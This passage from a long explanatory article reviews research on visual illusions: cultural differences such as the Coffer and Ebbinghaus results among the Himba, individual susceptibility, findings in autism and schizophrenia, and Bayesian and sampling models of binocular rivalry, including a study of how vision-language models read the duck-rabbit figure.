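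Later studies of children with poor vision give mixed evidence about the role of experience. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* reports that two children tested four to six days after surgery on both eyes were more susceptible to length illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo, than to size illusions such as the Ebbinghaus. Two children are too few to generalize from, but the result suggests that the Ebbinghaus illusion may depend more on experience. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* found that the Müller-Lyer illusion was stronger in children with visual impairments from birth than in children with healthy eyes, and that it weakened with age. We would expect the opposite if people acquired the illusion by looking at buildings, but this would make sense if blurring contributes to the illusion.

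Together, these findings make it very unlikely that carpentry creates the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they don't rule out an effect on its strength. Gandhi's test, for example, recorded only which line each child chose, so a child with a 5% illusion and a child with a 30% illusion could have given the same answers.

### Problems in the original data

Amir and Firestone also reexamined the cross-cultural studies. They applied modern statistics to Rivers's summary tables and found reliable differences in only 5 of 15 group comparisons, most of which involved two different versions of the test. In one of the more reliable results, the jungle-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas experienced a stronger illusion than the Todas. In a 1970 study in South Africa, rural Xhosa people experienced a stronger illusion than urban Xhosa people, which is also the reverse of what the carpentered-world hypothesis predicts.

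The 1966 study did not measure carpentry precisely. One person at each site filled in a questionnaire about the surroundings, and these descriptions do not match the illusion scores well.

| Group | Buildings described at the site | Müller-Lyer illusion |
|---|---|---|
| San | Semicircular windbreaks | Among the three weakest |
| Bété (Ivory Coast) | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
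| Ijaw (Niger Delta) | Nearly perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
| Zulu | Mostly round huts, about a quarter roughly rectangular | Slightly above average |
| Evanston | Highly carpentered | Strong |

The other group among the three with the weakest illusion was a sample of South African mine workers, who spent much of their time in a built environment. Segall and colleagues admitted that this result was surprising.

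They also excluded people whose answers suggested confusion, which removed more than half the sample in some groups. People could be excluded for choosing the line favoured by the illusion every time, but someone who experienced the illusion very strongly might also answer that way. With nobody excluded, the Zulu score would have been closer to the Western ones.

Translation was another problem, because many of the researchers relied on interpreters and weren't sure what people had been told. Confusion alone could make a strong illusion look weak. For example, someone with a strong illusion might choose the line with spreading fins in 10 of the 12 drawings, but if they misunderstood the question and guessed, they would choose it in about 6. One researcher also admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

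These problems make the 1966 data poor evidence that any group lacks the illusion. They don't show that the illusion is equally strong everywhere, and Amir and Firestone acknowledge that they can't explain every difference in the data.

### The Coffer figure in Namibia

Kroupin and colleagues have since reported much larger differences with other figures. Their best-known result uses the Coffer figure, designed by the vision scientist Anthony Norcia. It looks like a grid of rectangular panels, but it also contains 16 circles that most Western viewers don't notice at first.

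The researchers showed it to people in the US and UK, in a Namibian town, and in traditional villages of the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia who mostly live in round huts. They asked people what they saw, then whether they could see any other shapes. *What you see reveals where you come from* (blue News, 2025) gives the following breakdown.

| | Only circles | Circles first | Rectangles first | Only rectangles |
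|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 0% | 3% | 17% | 81% |
| Namibian town | 19% | 67% | 13% | About 1% |
| Himba villages | 48% | 48% | Under 3% | Under 2% |

*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of US and UK participants saw only rectangles in the Coffer figure or saw them first, while 96% of Himba villagers saw only circles or saw them first. Neither group was wrong, because the figure, like the Necker cube, supports both answers. When asked to look again, about half the villagers also found the rectangles.

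The explanation based on buildings is less certain. The town had more rectangular structures than the villages, yet 86% of its participants saw circles first or exclusively, a result much closer to the villagers' than to the Americans' and Britons'. Some of the townspeople might have grown up in villages, or something other than buildings might matter. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* also cautions that attributing the difference to the shape of people's houses would take more research.

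Amir and Firestone suggest that the Coffer result may reflect attention rather than a change in visual processing. People with similar visual systems may report different shapes because they attend to different parts of the same figure. This explanation is plausible for the Coffer figure, but less so for some of the other figures that Kroupin and colleagues tested.

Those figures include the café wall and a pattern in which smooth wavy lines look like zigzags. According to a *Science* news story quoted in *Culture literally changes how we see the world. Really!* (2025), most Himba villagers saw the wavy lines as wavy and the café wall's parallel lines as parallel, although both patterns fool most people from industrialized societies. Four of the study's six figures produced very large differences between the villagers and the US and UK participants, with the Namibian townspeople in between.

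The café wall result is especially surprising because Gregory attributed that illusion to early signals about brightness rather than learned rules about depth. If the result holds up, experience may affect processes that researchers had assumed were the same in everyone. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues cite the result as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view that culture has only a limited role in perception. The two positions are partly compatible, because the Müller-Lyer illusion could arise without experience of carpentry even if other illusions depend heavily on the environment.

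An adjustment task would help check the café wall result. Villagers would tilt the lines until they looked parallel, and the tilt they chose would measure the illusion without relying on how they describe lines. It would also show whether the illusion is absent or merely weak.

### The Ebbinghaus illusion among the Himba

Studies of the Ebbinghaus illusion have used a task with right and wrong answers. In *The ontogeny of visual context effects*, Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2015) showed children two orange discs and asked which was larger. One disc was always 100 pixels wide, and the other was 2 to 18 pixels wider or narrower. In most trials where grey discs surrounded the orange ones, the larger orange disc had large grey discs around it and the smaller one had small grey discs, so the illusion worked against the correct answer.

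Control trials without grey discs measured how well each child could judge size. A few others reversed the arrangement of the surrounding discs, which would reveal whether a child was simply choosing the orange disc with the bigger neighbours.

British children showed a clear illusion by age 7 or 8, whereas Himba children in traditional villages showed none until age 9 or 10. The illusion remained stronger in the British group into adulthood. Urban surroundings also influenced the illusion in children from Opuwo, the nearest town to the villages. The Himba children's ages were estimates because families don't usually keep birth records.

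These results also help distinguish between two explanations. The Himba might be better at ignoring distractions, or they might be less inclined to judge an object's size relative to its surroundings. The ability to ignore distractions keeps developing into early adulthood, so if the first explanation were right, the difference between the groups should keep growing as children get older. But the difference was stable from about age 10, so Bremner and colleagues favour the second explanation.

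Earlier studies had found that Himba adults judged the discs more accurately than British adults, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the weaker illusion among the Himba. One of these studies also found a stronger illusion in villagers who had visited a town even once. Amir and Firestone point out that the villagers had chosen whether to go, sometimes for health reasons, and that further visits were not associated with a stronger illusion. The visits may therefore not have caused the difference.

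Amir and Firestone accept that the environment may change the strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion but doubt that it creates the illusion, partly because guppies have it too. Scientific American describes a comparison of people in the US and China that found no strong difference in the illusion. Both countries have large urban populations, so this doesn't conflict with the Himba results.

### Literacy and the wording of questions

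City life also involves more reading and more pictures, and either might affect how people see illusions. Dolan (2021), in *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, describes a test of whether reading has an effect, carried out in Chennai, India. Huettig and colleagues compared 66 adults who couldn't read, 30 with low literacy, and 62 who were highly literate, matching the groups for socioeconomic status. Everyone saw 16 shape illusions and 6 colour illusions and answered a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether two lines were the same length.

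Participants also saw 22 control images, the same figures without the parts that cause the illusions, which help identify people who misunderstand the question or say "no" to everything. The researchers found no evidence that literacy affected the illusions, which makes reading an unlikely explanation for large cultural differences. However, the study did not compare city dwellers with people from remote villages, and yes-or-no answers can't distinguish a small illusion from a large one.

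### Differences between people in the same culture

Illusions also vary in strength among people with similar backgrounds. Jastrzębowska and colleagues note that retesting a person on the same illusion usually gives much the same result, so the differences aren't just measurement error. Some researchers have proposed that these differences come from a common factor, a general susceptibility that makes a person more prone to many illusions.

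One possible explanation for differences between individuals is the size of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. This area can be more than three times as large in one person as in another. Connections within it let one part of an image affect how a person sees the parts around it. If these connections don't lengthen in proportion to the area, people with a larger primary visual cortex should be less influenced by surroundings and experience weaker illusions. Earlier studies had found this pattern for the Ebbinghaus illusion and a version of the Ponzo illusion.

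Jastrzębowska and colleagues couldn't replicate this relationship, and they found no significant correlations among the 13 illusions they measured. But they tested only 30 people, and with a sample that small, a correlation has to be about 0.36 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the many pairs of illusions. The study could easily have missed a weak common factor. If two illusions each had a correlation of 0.5 with the same underlying trait and nothing else linked them, their correlation with each other would be only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5).

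Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023) tested 250 people on 10 illusions and reached the opposite conclusion in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*. They argue that adjustment tasks rely too much on people's judgements of their own experience, and that earlier studies used too narrow a range of figures. Their participants instead answered questions such as "Which line is longer?" as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers used a computer to vary the true difference between the lines and the strength of the inducers, then measured how much each person's errors increased as the inducers got stronger.

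The model that best fitted the results included a general factor, which the researchers named Factor *i*. Its correlation with susceptibility was 0.83 for the vertical–horizontal illusion, 0.76 for the Müller-Lyer, 0.65 for the Ponzo and 0.64 for the Ebbinghaus, but only 0.19 for the Delboeuf illusion, in which a surrounding ring changes a disc's apparent size. The square of each correlation is the share of the differences between people that the factor explains, from 69% for the vertical–horizontal illusion to 4% for the Delboeuf.

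Factor *i* may reflect more than susceptibility to illusions. Makowski and colleagues acknowledge that error rates also depend on how people balance speed against accuracy, so someone who rushes might make more errors with every figure. Precision in judging size could matter too. *The BTPI*, a study of an online test battery, found that people who were worse at telling sizes apart had larger Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions, though the bar experiment with the vertical–horizontal illusion had found no reliable link of this kind.

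There may instead be several factors, each shared by illusions with similar causes. *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences* found three groups of lightness illusions. In one group, a patch looks more like its surroundings, and in another it looks less like them. The third group consists mostly of variants of White's effect, in which grey patches on black and white stripes look different depending on which stripes they interrupt. By contrast, *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O’Brien-Cornsweet illusions* tested the Ponzo illusion and two brightness illusions, and found that the data were seven to nine times more likely if susceptibility to one was unrelated to susceptibility to the others. We would expect this pattern if illusions have many different causes.

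### Transfer between observers

The direction of the Müller-Lyer error transfers very widely. Every Murray Islander whom Rivers tested, all nine newly sighted children and several other species erred in the same direction. The illusion's strength is less predictable, so a version that makes a line look longer to nearly everyone might not be strong enough to hide a true 20% difference in length from every viewer.

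The café wall illusion may transfer less widely. If the results from Namibia hold up, most people in industrialized societies see it, but only a minority of Himba villagers do. This is more like the uneven transfer of adversarial examples between Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers. The two groups would be like networks with the same design trained on different images.

Even among people with similar backgrounds, resistance to one illusion poorly predicts resistance to another with a different cause. For example, testing a person on the Delboeuf illusion would reveal little about how well White's effect would deceive them. In Makowski and colleagues' model, the general factor implies a correlation of only about 0.07 between the two illusions.

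## Illusions in autism and schizophrenia

Over several decades, researchers have reported that certain illusions are weaker in autistic people and in people with schizophrenia. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often changes how people respond to sights and sounds. Schizophrenia can involve hallucinations (perceiving things that aren't there) and delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence).

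These reports could test the claim that illusions are a side effect of guesses that usually make perception more accurate. If an illusion comes from a prior, a person whose priors carry less weight should judge the figure more accurately. But that person should also make larger errors when the evidence is noisy or ambiguous and a good prior would have helped.

### Weak priors and precise senses

In 2012, Pellicano and Burr proposed that autistic people rely less on priors. Brock replied that more precise sensory signals would have the same effect. The formula for perceived speed shows why a weak illusion is consistent with both explanations. With a prior standard deviation of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 3, a pattern moving at 10 seems on average to move at 6.4. A flatter prior, with a standard deviation of 6, raises the estimate to 10 × 36/(36 + 9) = 8. Keeping the original prior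 but reducing the noise standard deviation to 2 also gives 10 × 16/(16 + 4) = 8.

The two observers differ in other ways. In the table, the true speeds have a standard deviation of 4, and errors are squared as before.

| | Estimate at speed 10 | Sensory noise | Average error | Average error if the noise doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original observer | 6.4 | 3 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| Flatter prior | 8 | 3 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
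| More precise senses | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

Only the flatter prior has a drawback, which grows with the noise. More precise senses make the observer better at everything, including telling similar speeds apart. A flatter prior doesn't improve that ability, because the formula multiplies real differences and noise by the same fraction. Researchers therefore have to measure how well people tell similar speeds apart, as well as how large their illusion is, to distinguish the two explanations.

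### Illusion studies of autistic people

Happé (1996) tested autistic children on six illusions and found that they were less susceptible than other children. The idea behind the study was "weak central coherence", the theory that autistic people focus on details and are less inclined to combine them into a whole. This explanation is not Bayesian, because a person who ignores the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure would judge the lines accurately whatever their priors.

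Later studies mostly failed to replicate Happé's result. In *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children*, Ropar and Mitchell had 23 autistic children and teenagers adjust one part of a figure until it matched another. This measures the strength of an illusion, whereas Happé had classified spoken answers as showing an illusion or not. The Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions were as strong as in the comparison groups, the horizontal–vertical illusion was absent, and the Müller-Lyer illusion was stronger than usual. They also tried a task modelled on Happé's and again found no difference between the groups. Their second study gave largely the same results.

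In *Intact Susceptibility to Visual Illusions in Autistic Individuals*, Mazuz, Hadad and Ganel (2025) tested 41 autistic and 40 non-autistic people, most of them adults. They used forced choice to measure each person's susceptibility to illusions, from the point of subjective equality, and precision, from the smallest size difference the person could reliably detect.

| | Illusion, autistic group | Illusion, non-autistic group | Detectable difference, autistic group | Detectable difference, non-autistic group |
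|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzo | 39.4% | 35.6% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Ebbinghaus | 46.3% | 43.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Height–width | 2.3% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and all three illusions were on average slightly larger in the autistic group. The results therefore support neither weaker priors nor more precise senses. The groups may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for the Ponzo illusion, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 6 percentage points weaker in autistic people to 14 points stronger. The researchers also excluded people whose answers didn't fit a smooth curve, which removed eight autistic and four non-autistic participants from the Ponzo comparison.

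Some studies do find weaker illusions in autistic people. Bölte and colleagues reported this for the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions in adults. *The Shepard Illusion Is Reduced in Children With an Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports it for a drawing of two tables whose identical tops seem to have different shapes, and attributes the difference to perception rather than attention. Age doesn't explain why the studies disagree, since both results occur in children and in adults. Mazuz and colleagues suspect that the studies' methods explain it, because spoken reports might hide an illusion that careful measurement would reveal.

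The evidence does not support a general resistance to illusions in autism. A general weakening of priors would also not easily explain Ropar and Mitchell's results, in which one illusion was absent and another was unusually strong in the same children.

### The hollow mask

Research on schizophrenia has concentrated on the hollow-mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary convex face. In *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia*, Notredame, Pins and colleagues (2014) treat this as a clear case of a prior, that faces are convex, overriding sensory evidence.

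The illusion depends on viewing distance, as this explanation predicts. Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, note that beyond a certain distance the mask looks convex even with both eyes open, while close up it looks hollow even with one eye closed. Suppose experience makes a convex face 1,000 times as probable as a hollow one. If the depth information from across a room favours "hollow" by 100 to 1, "convex" is still 10 times as probable. If the depth information at close range favours "hollow" by 10,000 to 1, "hollow" is 10 times as probable. A person would see the mask correctly from across the room if their prior were only 50 to 1, or if they had the usual prior but their depth information were 20 times as strong.

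King, Hodgekins and colleagues (2016), in *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia*, list five studies of this illusion, each with 13 to 30 patients. All five found it weaker in people with schizophrenia. In one, by Keane and colleagues, patients with more severe "positive" symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, resisted the illusion more. In another, patients resisted the illusion soon after entering hospital but no longer differed from the comparison group a week before leaving. This suggests that resistance reflects a person's current state rather than a permanent trait. Fradkin and Silverstein (2022), in *Resistance to depth inversion illusions*, propose using resistance to monitor when symptoms emerge and recede.

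Most people with schizophrenia still see the hollow-mask illusion, even though it is weaker for them. Wichowicz (2016), in *Hollow mask illusion*, showed a rotating mask of Charlie Chaplin to 58 patients hospitalized with schizophrenia and 58 healthy people. Only about 30% of the patients saw the hollow side correctly, roughly three times the share in the general population. In *Monocular depth perception or relief in the hollow-face illusion in the schizophrenia*, most people with schizophrenia who looked with one eye also saw the mask as convex.

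Wichowicz suggests that the mask could help with diagnosis in doubtful cases. It would be useless as a general test, because about 97% of the people who saw through the illusion would not have schizophrenia. About 1% of people have the condition, so in a group of 1,000, about 3 of the 10 people with schizophrenia would see the mask correctly, as would about 99 of the other 990. In doubtful cases, patients are more likely to have schizophrenia, but doctors often need to distinguish it from another condition, and Wichowicz's comparison group was healthy.

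Other conditions and states also weaken the illusion. Notredame and colleagues list small studies that found this weakening in volunteers who had missed a night's sleep or taken THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, and in people withdrawing from alcohol. *State anxiety influences P300 and P600 event-related potentials over parietal regions* mentions reports that people with anxiety are less susceptible. Seeing the mask accurately therefore doesn't show whether a person is ill or healthy.

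### Other illusions in schizophrenia

If priors were weak in general, other illusions should be weaker as well. The studies that King and colleagues reviewed do not show this.

| Illusion | People with schizophrenia compared with healthy people |
|---|---|
| Contrast–contrast (a patch looks fainter inside a high-contrast surround) | Weaker in four studies |
| Ebbinghaus | Weaker in one study, no different in another |
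| Ponzo | Weaker in one study |
| Hermann grid | Weaker in one study, but only at high contrast |
| Brightness illusions | No different in two studies |
| Müller-Lyer | Stronger in three studies, mixed or inconclusive in three others |

The Müller-Lyer results are the hardest to reconcile with weak priors. If Gregory's depth-scaling rule causes both the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions, weakening the rule should weaken both. But Kantrowitz and colleagues found a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion and a weaker Ponzo illusion in the same 38 patients. Either the two illusions have different causes, or the patients differed from controls in something other than this rule.

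Two later papers seem to contradict each other. Grzeczkowski, Roinishvili and colleagues (2018), in *Is the perception of illusions abnormal in schizophrenia?*, tested one group of patients on seven illusions and found no significant differences from healthy people. They then tested 59 patients on ten illusions and found a difference in only one. They concluded that the perception of illusions is "mostly intact". Costa, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review of visual illusions in schizophrenia*, examined 45 studies and found agreement that patients process most categories of illusion abnormally, especially hollow faces and the Müller-Lyer figure.

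But an "abnormal" illusion can be weaker or stronger than usual. In the studies King and colleagues reviewed, the hollow-face illusion was weaker in patients and the Müller-Lyer illusion was often stronger, so agreement that both are abnormal is not evidence that patients resist illusions in general. Such a general resistance would also be surprising, because susceptibility to one illusion is a poor predictor of susceptibility to another in the general population.

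Moser, Yu and colleagues (2026) report another null result in *Illusory size effects in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*. They showed participants two discs against a picture of a hallway, which makes the lower disc look smaller. The illusion was about equally strong in 24 people with schizophrenia, 16 with bipolar disorder and 39 with no history of psychosis. Resistance to the hollow-mask illusion therefore looks fairly specific, and may occur only during more severe phases of the illness.

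### Medication, attention and the task

Most patients in these studies take antipsychotic drugs, which could themselves change perception. Diržius and colleagues found the largest Müller-Lyer errors in the patients on the highest doses, but they tested only four patients. Grzeczkowski and colleagues found no link between illusions and the type of medication. People with more severe symptoms may receive more medication, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the symptoms from those of the drugs.

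Notredame and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain why patients sometimes judge illusions more accurately than healthy people. This is true only of tasks in which guessing makes answers less accurate. Someone who always sees the hollow mask as convex would get every answer wrong if they paid attention throughout. If they guessed on a fifth of the trials, they would be right on about 10% of them and would seem to resist the illusion. Trials with a real convex face can expose this, because guessing lowers accuracy there.

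In the largest study of the contrast–contrast illusion, Barch and colleagues found a weaker illusion in patients, but the difference was no longer significant after they accounted for lapses in attention. Even before that adjustment, the effect was notably smaller than the one Dakin and colleagues had found in 15 patients.

King and colleagues point out a further problem with forced-choice answers. A person has to decide how large a difference must look before they report it, and groups may set this threshold differently even if they see the same thing. King and colleagues recommend adjustment and matching tasks as alternatives.

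### Weak and strong priors in psychosis

Weak priors may explain schizophrenia even though people with the illness can hold unusually firm beliefs. In one account, described by Notredame and colleagues, weak priors lead the brain to give too much weight to sensory signals, so ordinary events keep seeming surprising. The person then forms a strange belief to make sense of these events, and this delusion becomes rigid because nothing else explains the experience.

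Hallucinations have also led researchers to propose the opposite theory, that priors are too strong and people perceive what they expect with little support from the senses. On its own, this theory predicts stronger illusions, which fits many of the Müller-Lyer results but not the hollow-mask results.

A third theory, circular inference, can produce either outcome. It proposes that the brain can count the same information more than once as signals pass back and forth between its lower and higher levels. In the speed example, counting the sensory evidence twice halves its apparent variance from 9 to 4.5 and raises the estimate from 6.4 to 7.8. Counting the prior twice lowers the estimate to 4.7. In both cases the observer is too confident. Counting the sensory evidence twice resembles having more precise senses, but the observer would be no better at telling similar speeds apart.

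Priors could also be weak at one level of the brain and strong at another, which would allow the same person to see the hollow mask correctly and also hallucinate. But a theory this flexible can explain a weaker illusion, a stronger one or no change, so researchers can test it only if they specify in advance which priors are weak and which illusions depend on them.

### Evidence for a cost

People with schizophrenia seem to have difficulty where priors would help, and the best evidence comes from contour integration, the ability to join separate edges into one outline. In a typical task, people look for a rounded shape made of short, aligned segments among many randomly tilted ones. Assuming that edges tend to continue smoothly makes the shape easier to find. *Perceptual organization and its visual subcomponents in schizophrenia and schizotypy* (Cessa, Ghiani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed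 44 studies and found robust difficulties with such tasks, especially in people with disorganized thinking or speech.

To show that poor contour integration is a drawback of resisting illusions, researchers would have to find both in the same people. Schallmo and colleagues came close with 28 patients, who were worse at detecting contours but were less impaired by the surrounding pattern. Notredame and colleagues report that the two measures were correlated. But the experiment did not test the hollow-mask illusion, and poor contour integration might have causes other than a weak prior.

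The most relevant evidence on autism comes from a test in which Binur and colleagues blurred rectangles whose height affects how wide they look. Without blur, the illusion was equally strong in autistic and non-autistic people. Blur strengthened the illusion in non-autistic people, as the Bayesian formula predicts when sensory evidence becomes less reliable, but didn't change it in autistic people. A flatter prior can't explain this, because it would weaken the illusion without blur, and the illusion would still grow as blur increased.

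The result suggests instead that autistic people adjust less to changes in the reliability of what they see, which could make their perception less accurate. In the speed example, an observer who kept the original weighting after the noise doubled would have an average error of 16.8 instead of 11.1. The model predicts this larger error, but Binur and colleagues did not observe it, because their result concerns the size of the illusion.

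Moser and colleagues asked some of their participants about perceptual anomalies in daily life. People who reported more anomalies tended to experience a weaker hallway illusion, whatever their diagnosis. The correlation was only −0.26, so the strength of the illusion accounted for about 7% of the variation in these reports. The correlation also doesn't show that a weaker use of context caused the anomalies.

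## Ambiguous figures and binocular rivalry

*Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* distinguishes the hollow mask, which gives one stable, mistaken percept, from the Necker cube, which gives two percepts that alternate. From across a room, the mask looks like an ordinary face for as long as most people watch it, whereas the cube's appearance changes every few seconds. Neither view of the cube is wrong, so it does not fit neatly into the category of adversarial examples.

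### Images with more than one reading

Rubin's vase is a two-tone picture that people see either as a vase or as two faces in profile. The duck-rabbit, which the psychologist Joseph Jastrow made famous in 1899, is a drawing of a head in which the duck's beak can also be seen as the rabbit's ears. Motion can be ambiguous too. If a screen shows the flat projection of dots on a transparent turning sphere, nothing indicates which dots are at the front, and the sphere seems to reverse direction from time to time.

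In binocular rivalry, the ambiguity comes from showing each eye a different image, such as stripes that tilt left for one eye and right for the other. People mostly see one set of stripes at a time instead of a blend. As their perception switches, they may see patches of both, which according to *Perceptual multistability* (2025) does not happen with ambiguous figures. But it is a simplification to say that people see either one image or the other. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) object that experiments reduce a rich experience to a few answer categories. *Seeing Double* studies people who say they can see both readings of an ambiguous picture at once.

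Binocular rivalry is harder to defend as reasonable than the Necker cube's reversals, because one of two clearly visible images disappears. Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum (2012) argue in *Multistability and Perceptual Inference* that ignoring one image still makes sense. Outside the laboratory, both eyes look at the same scene, so if their images conflict, at least one doesn't show that scene, perhaps because something is blocking that eye's view.

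### The duck-rabbit at a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it is balanced between two answers. Suppose a program answers "duck" when its score for an image is above zero and "rabbit" when the score is below zero. An image that scores 0.01 is almost perfectly ambiguous, but the program answers "duck" every time. If a small change to the image lowers the score to −0.01, the program always answers "rabbit".

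Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, rotated the duck-rabbit one degree at a time to test whether five vision-language models would switch interpretations at a particular angle. All five favoured the duck when the picture was upright, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. Because the models might have memorized such a famous figure, the researchers also generated 50 new duck-rabbit images. Depending on the model, the preferred interpretation reversed at a particular angle for 37 to 44 of these. There was no such reversal for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side.

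The models resembled people in other ways. A red circle near the rabbit's mouth made them more likely to answer "rabbit", and one near the beak made them more likely to answer "duck", which roughly matches where people look when they see each animal. Adding "It's Easter" to the question also made "rabbit" more likely. Brugger and Brugger had found that people, too, were more likely to see a rabbit at Easter than in October. Such hints mattered when the picture was ambiguous but had almost no effect when it showed only one animal.

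The model that Takatsuki and colleagues examined most closely also tended to name one animal at a time. Near the boundary, it assigned about 10% of the probability to answers naming several animals, compared with at least 98% for the side-by-side pictures.

The models don't alternate between interpretations. Each one encodes a fixed image and generates an answer. Asking again can produce a different answer because word choice may be partly random, but the researchers don't count this as perceptual switching. A person who stares at the duck-rabbit alternates between seeing a duck and a rabbit while the picture stays the same, so something in the viewer must be changing.

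### Valleys, noise and adaptation

Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget (2011), in *Bayesian sampling in visual perception*, model this change as movement over a landscape with two valleys, one for each percept. Let r be the difference in activity between two groups of nerve cells that support the rival percepts. The height of the landscape is

E(r) = r²(r² − 2) − g·r

where g measures how strongly the image favours percept A. When g is 0, the valleys are at r = 1 and r = −1, and both are 1 unit deep, measured from the ridge between them. The system tends to roll to the bottom of a valley and stay there, but random noise in the cells' activity keeps shaking it, and occasionally a large shake carries it over the ridge. The percept then changes.

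Deeper valleys hold the system for longer. The average dwell time, meaning how long a percept lasts before it changes, rises roughly exponentially with depth:

dwell time ≈ constant × e^(depth/noise)

Suppose the noise is 0.4 and each percept lasts 6.6 seconds on average when the valleys are equally deep. Setting g to 0.2 tilts the landscape, so that valley A is about 1.2 deep and valley B about 0.8. Percept A then lasts 6.6 × e^0.5 = 10.9 seconds and percept B lasts 6.6 × e^−0.5 = 4.0 seconds, so a 20% change in each depth makes A last 2.7 times as long as B.

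The 6.6-second figure is the average for the Necker cube in Pastukhov, García-Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity*. People watched each display for five minutes at a time and pressed keys to report what they saw. The average was 2.4 seconds for binocular rivalry and 11.4 seconds for the rotating sphere, with large differences between people.

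Individual dwell times also vary. Very short ones are rare, but they would be the most common if noise alone caused the switches, because a switch would then be equally likely at every moment. The distribution rises to a peak and then falls off in a long tail, and a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of about 3.7 fits it well. With an average of 6.6 seconds, this curve peaks at about 4.8 seconds.

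Slow adaptation can explain the shortage of very short dwell times. The cells that support the current percept gradually tire, which makes their valley shallower, so a switch becomes more likely as time passes. But adaptation can't be the whole explanation either. *A Common Neurodynamical Mechanism Could Mediate Externally Induced and Intrinsically Generated Transitions* shows that a model without noise stays in one valley forever or alternates at regular intervals, depending on how strong the adaptation is.

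Pastukhov and colleagues looked for the settings of such a model that reproduced each person's data. For 21 of 24 data sets, the settings fell in a small region close to the point where regular alternation begins. In that region, the model held a percept steadily but still responded to small changes in its input. They conclude that alternation reflects a useful compromise between stability and sensitivity. If so, alternation is a side effect of good design, like the illusions that come from sensible priors. The model shows that the compromise exists, but not that evolution selected it.

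### Levelt's laws

In 1965, Willem Levelt proposed four rules for how the strength of each eye's image, such as its contrast, affects rivalry. *The ‘laws’ of binocular rivalry* (Brascamp, Klink and Levelt, 2015) revised them to fit later experiments.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthening one image increases the share of time people see it | Unchanged |
| 2 | Strengthening one image shortens the other's dwell times and leaves its own the same | A larger difference in strength mainly lengthens the stronger image's dwell times |
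| 3 | Strengthening one image makes switches more frequent | A larger difference in strength makes switches less frequent |
| 4 | Strengthening both images equally makes switches more frequent | Usually true, but may reverse when the images are barely visible |

The original second law came from experiments that fixed one eye's image at high strength and varied the strength of the other, weaker image. When researchers also tested a weak fixed image, they found the opposite pattern.

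The valley model is consistent with the revised second and third laws. In the example, tilting the landscape made the stronger percept last 4.3 seconds longer but the weaker one only 2.6 seconds shorter. A full cycle therefore took 14.9 seconds instead of 13.2, so switches became less frequent.

Brascamp and colleagues report that the revised laws also hold for the rotating sphere and for overlapping moving stripes, which suggests that different kinds of multistable perception share a mechanism. But in *Levelt’s laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete*, Skerswetat, Formankiewicz and Waugh (2018) found that none of the laws held when one eye saw a pattern made of differences in brightness and the other saw one made of differences in contrast.

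### Alternation as sampling

The valley model describes how percepts alternate, but not why a visual system should work this way. An observer that always chose the most probable interpretation would never switch, even if that interpretation were only 51% probable. According to the sampling account, the brain instead draws interpretations from its posterior distribution one after another, so more probable interpretations appear more often.

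Moreno-Bote and colleagues derived a test of this idea. Seven people watched two overlapping sets of stripes slide in different directions for a minute at a time, and held down a key to show which set seemed to be behind. The researchers could favour one answer by changing the spacing of the stripes, their speed, or the small difference between the two eyes' views that signals depth. If one cue alone makes people see percept A for a fraction f₁ of the time, and another alone gives f₂, then two independent cues together should give

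f = f₁f₂ / (f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂))

because this is how probabilities combine. Two cues that each give 70% should together give 84%. If people simply followed the stronger cue, the answer would stay at 70%. The results closely matched the formula, which has no adjustable numbers, and did not fit the stronger-cue rule.

This is good evidence that shares of viewing time combine as probabilities do. It is also consistent with the valley model, which gives the same formula if the tilts from the two cues add up. Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat noisy movement between valleys as the brain's way of sampling. The shares may still differ from the brain's probabilities. The formula would also hold if the brain squared its probabilities before sampling, and a reading with a 60% probability would then be visible 69% of the time.

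The version by Gershman and colleagues differs more from the usual model because it has no adaptation. It divides the image into patches that switch at random but tend to match their neighbours. The whole percept changes only after enough patches have switched, and adding up many random waits produces a peaked distribution of dwell times. The model also predicts that a new percept will start in one place and spread, as it does when people view ring-shaped patterns. A gap in the ring slows the spread in both people and the model.

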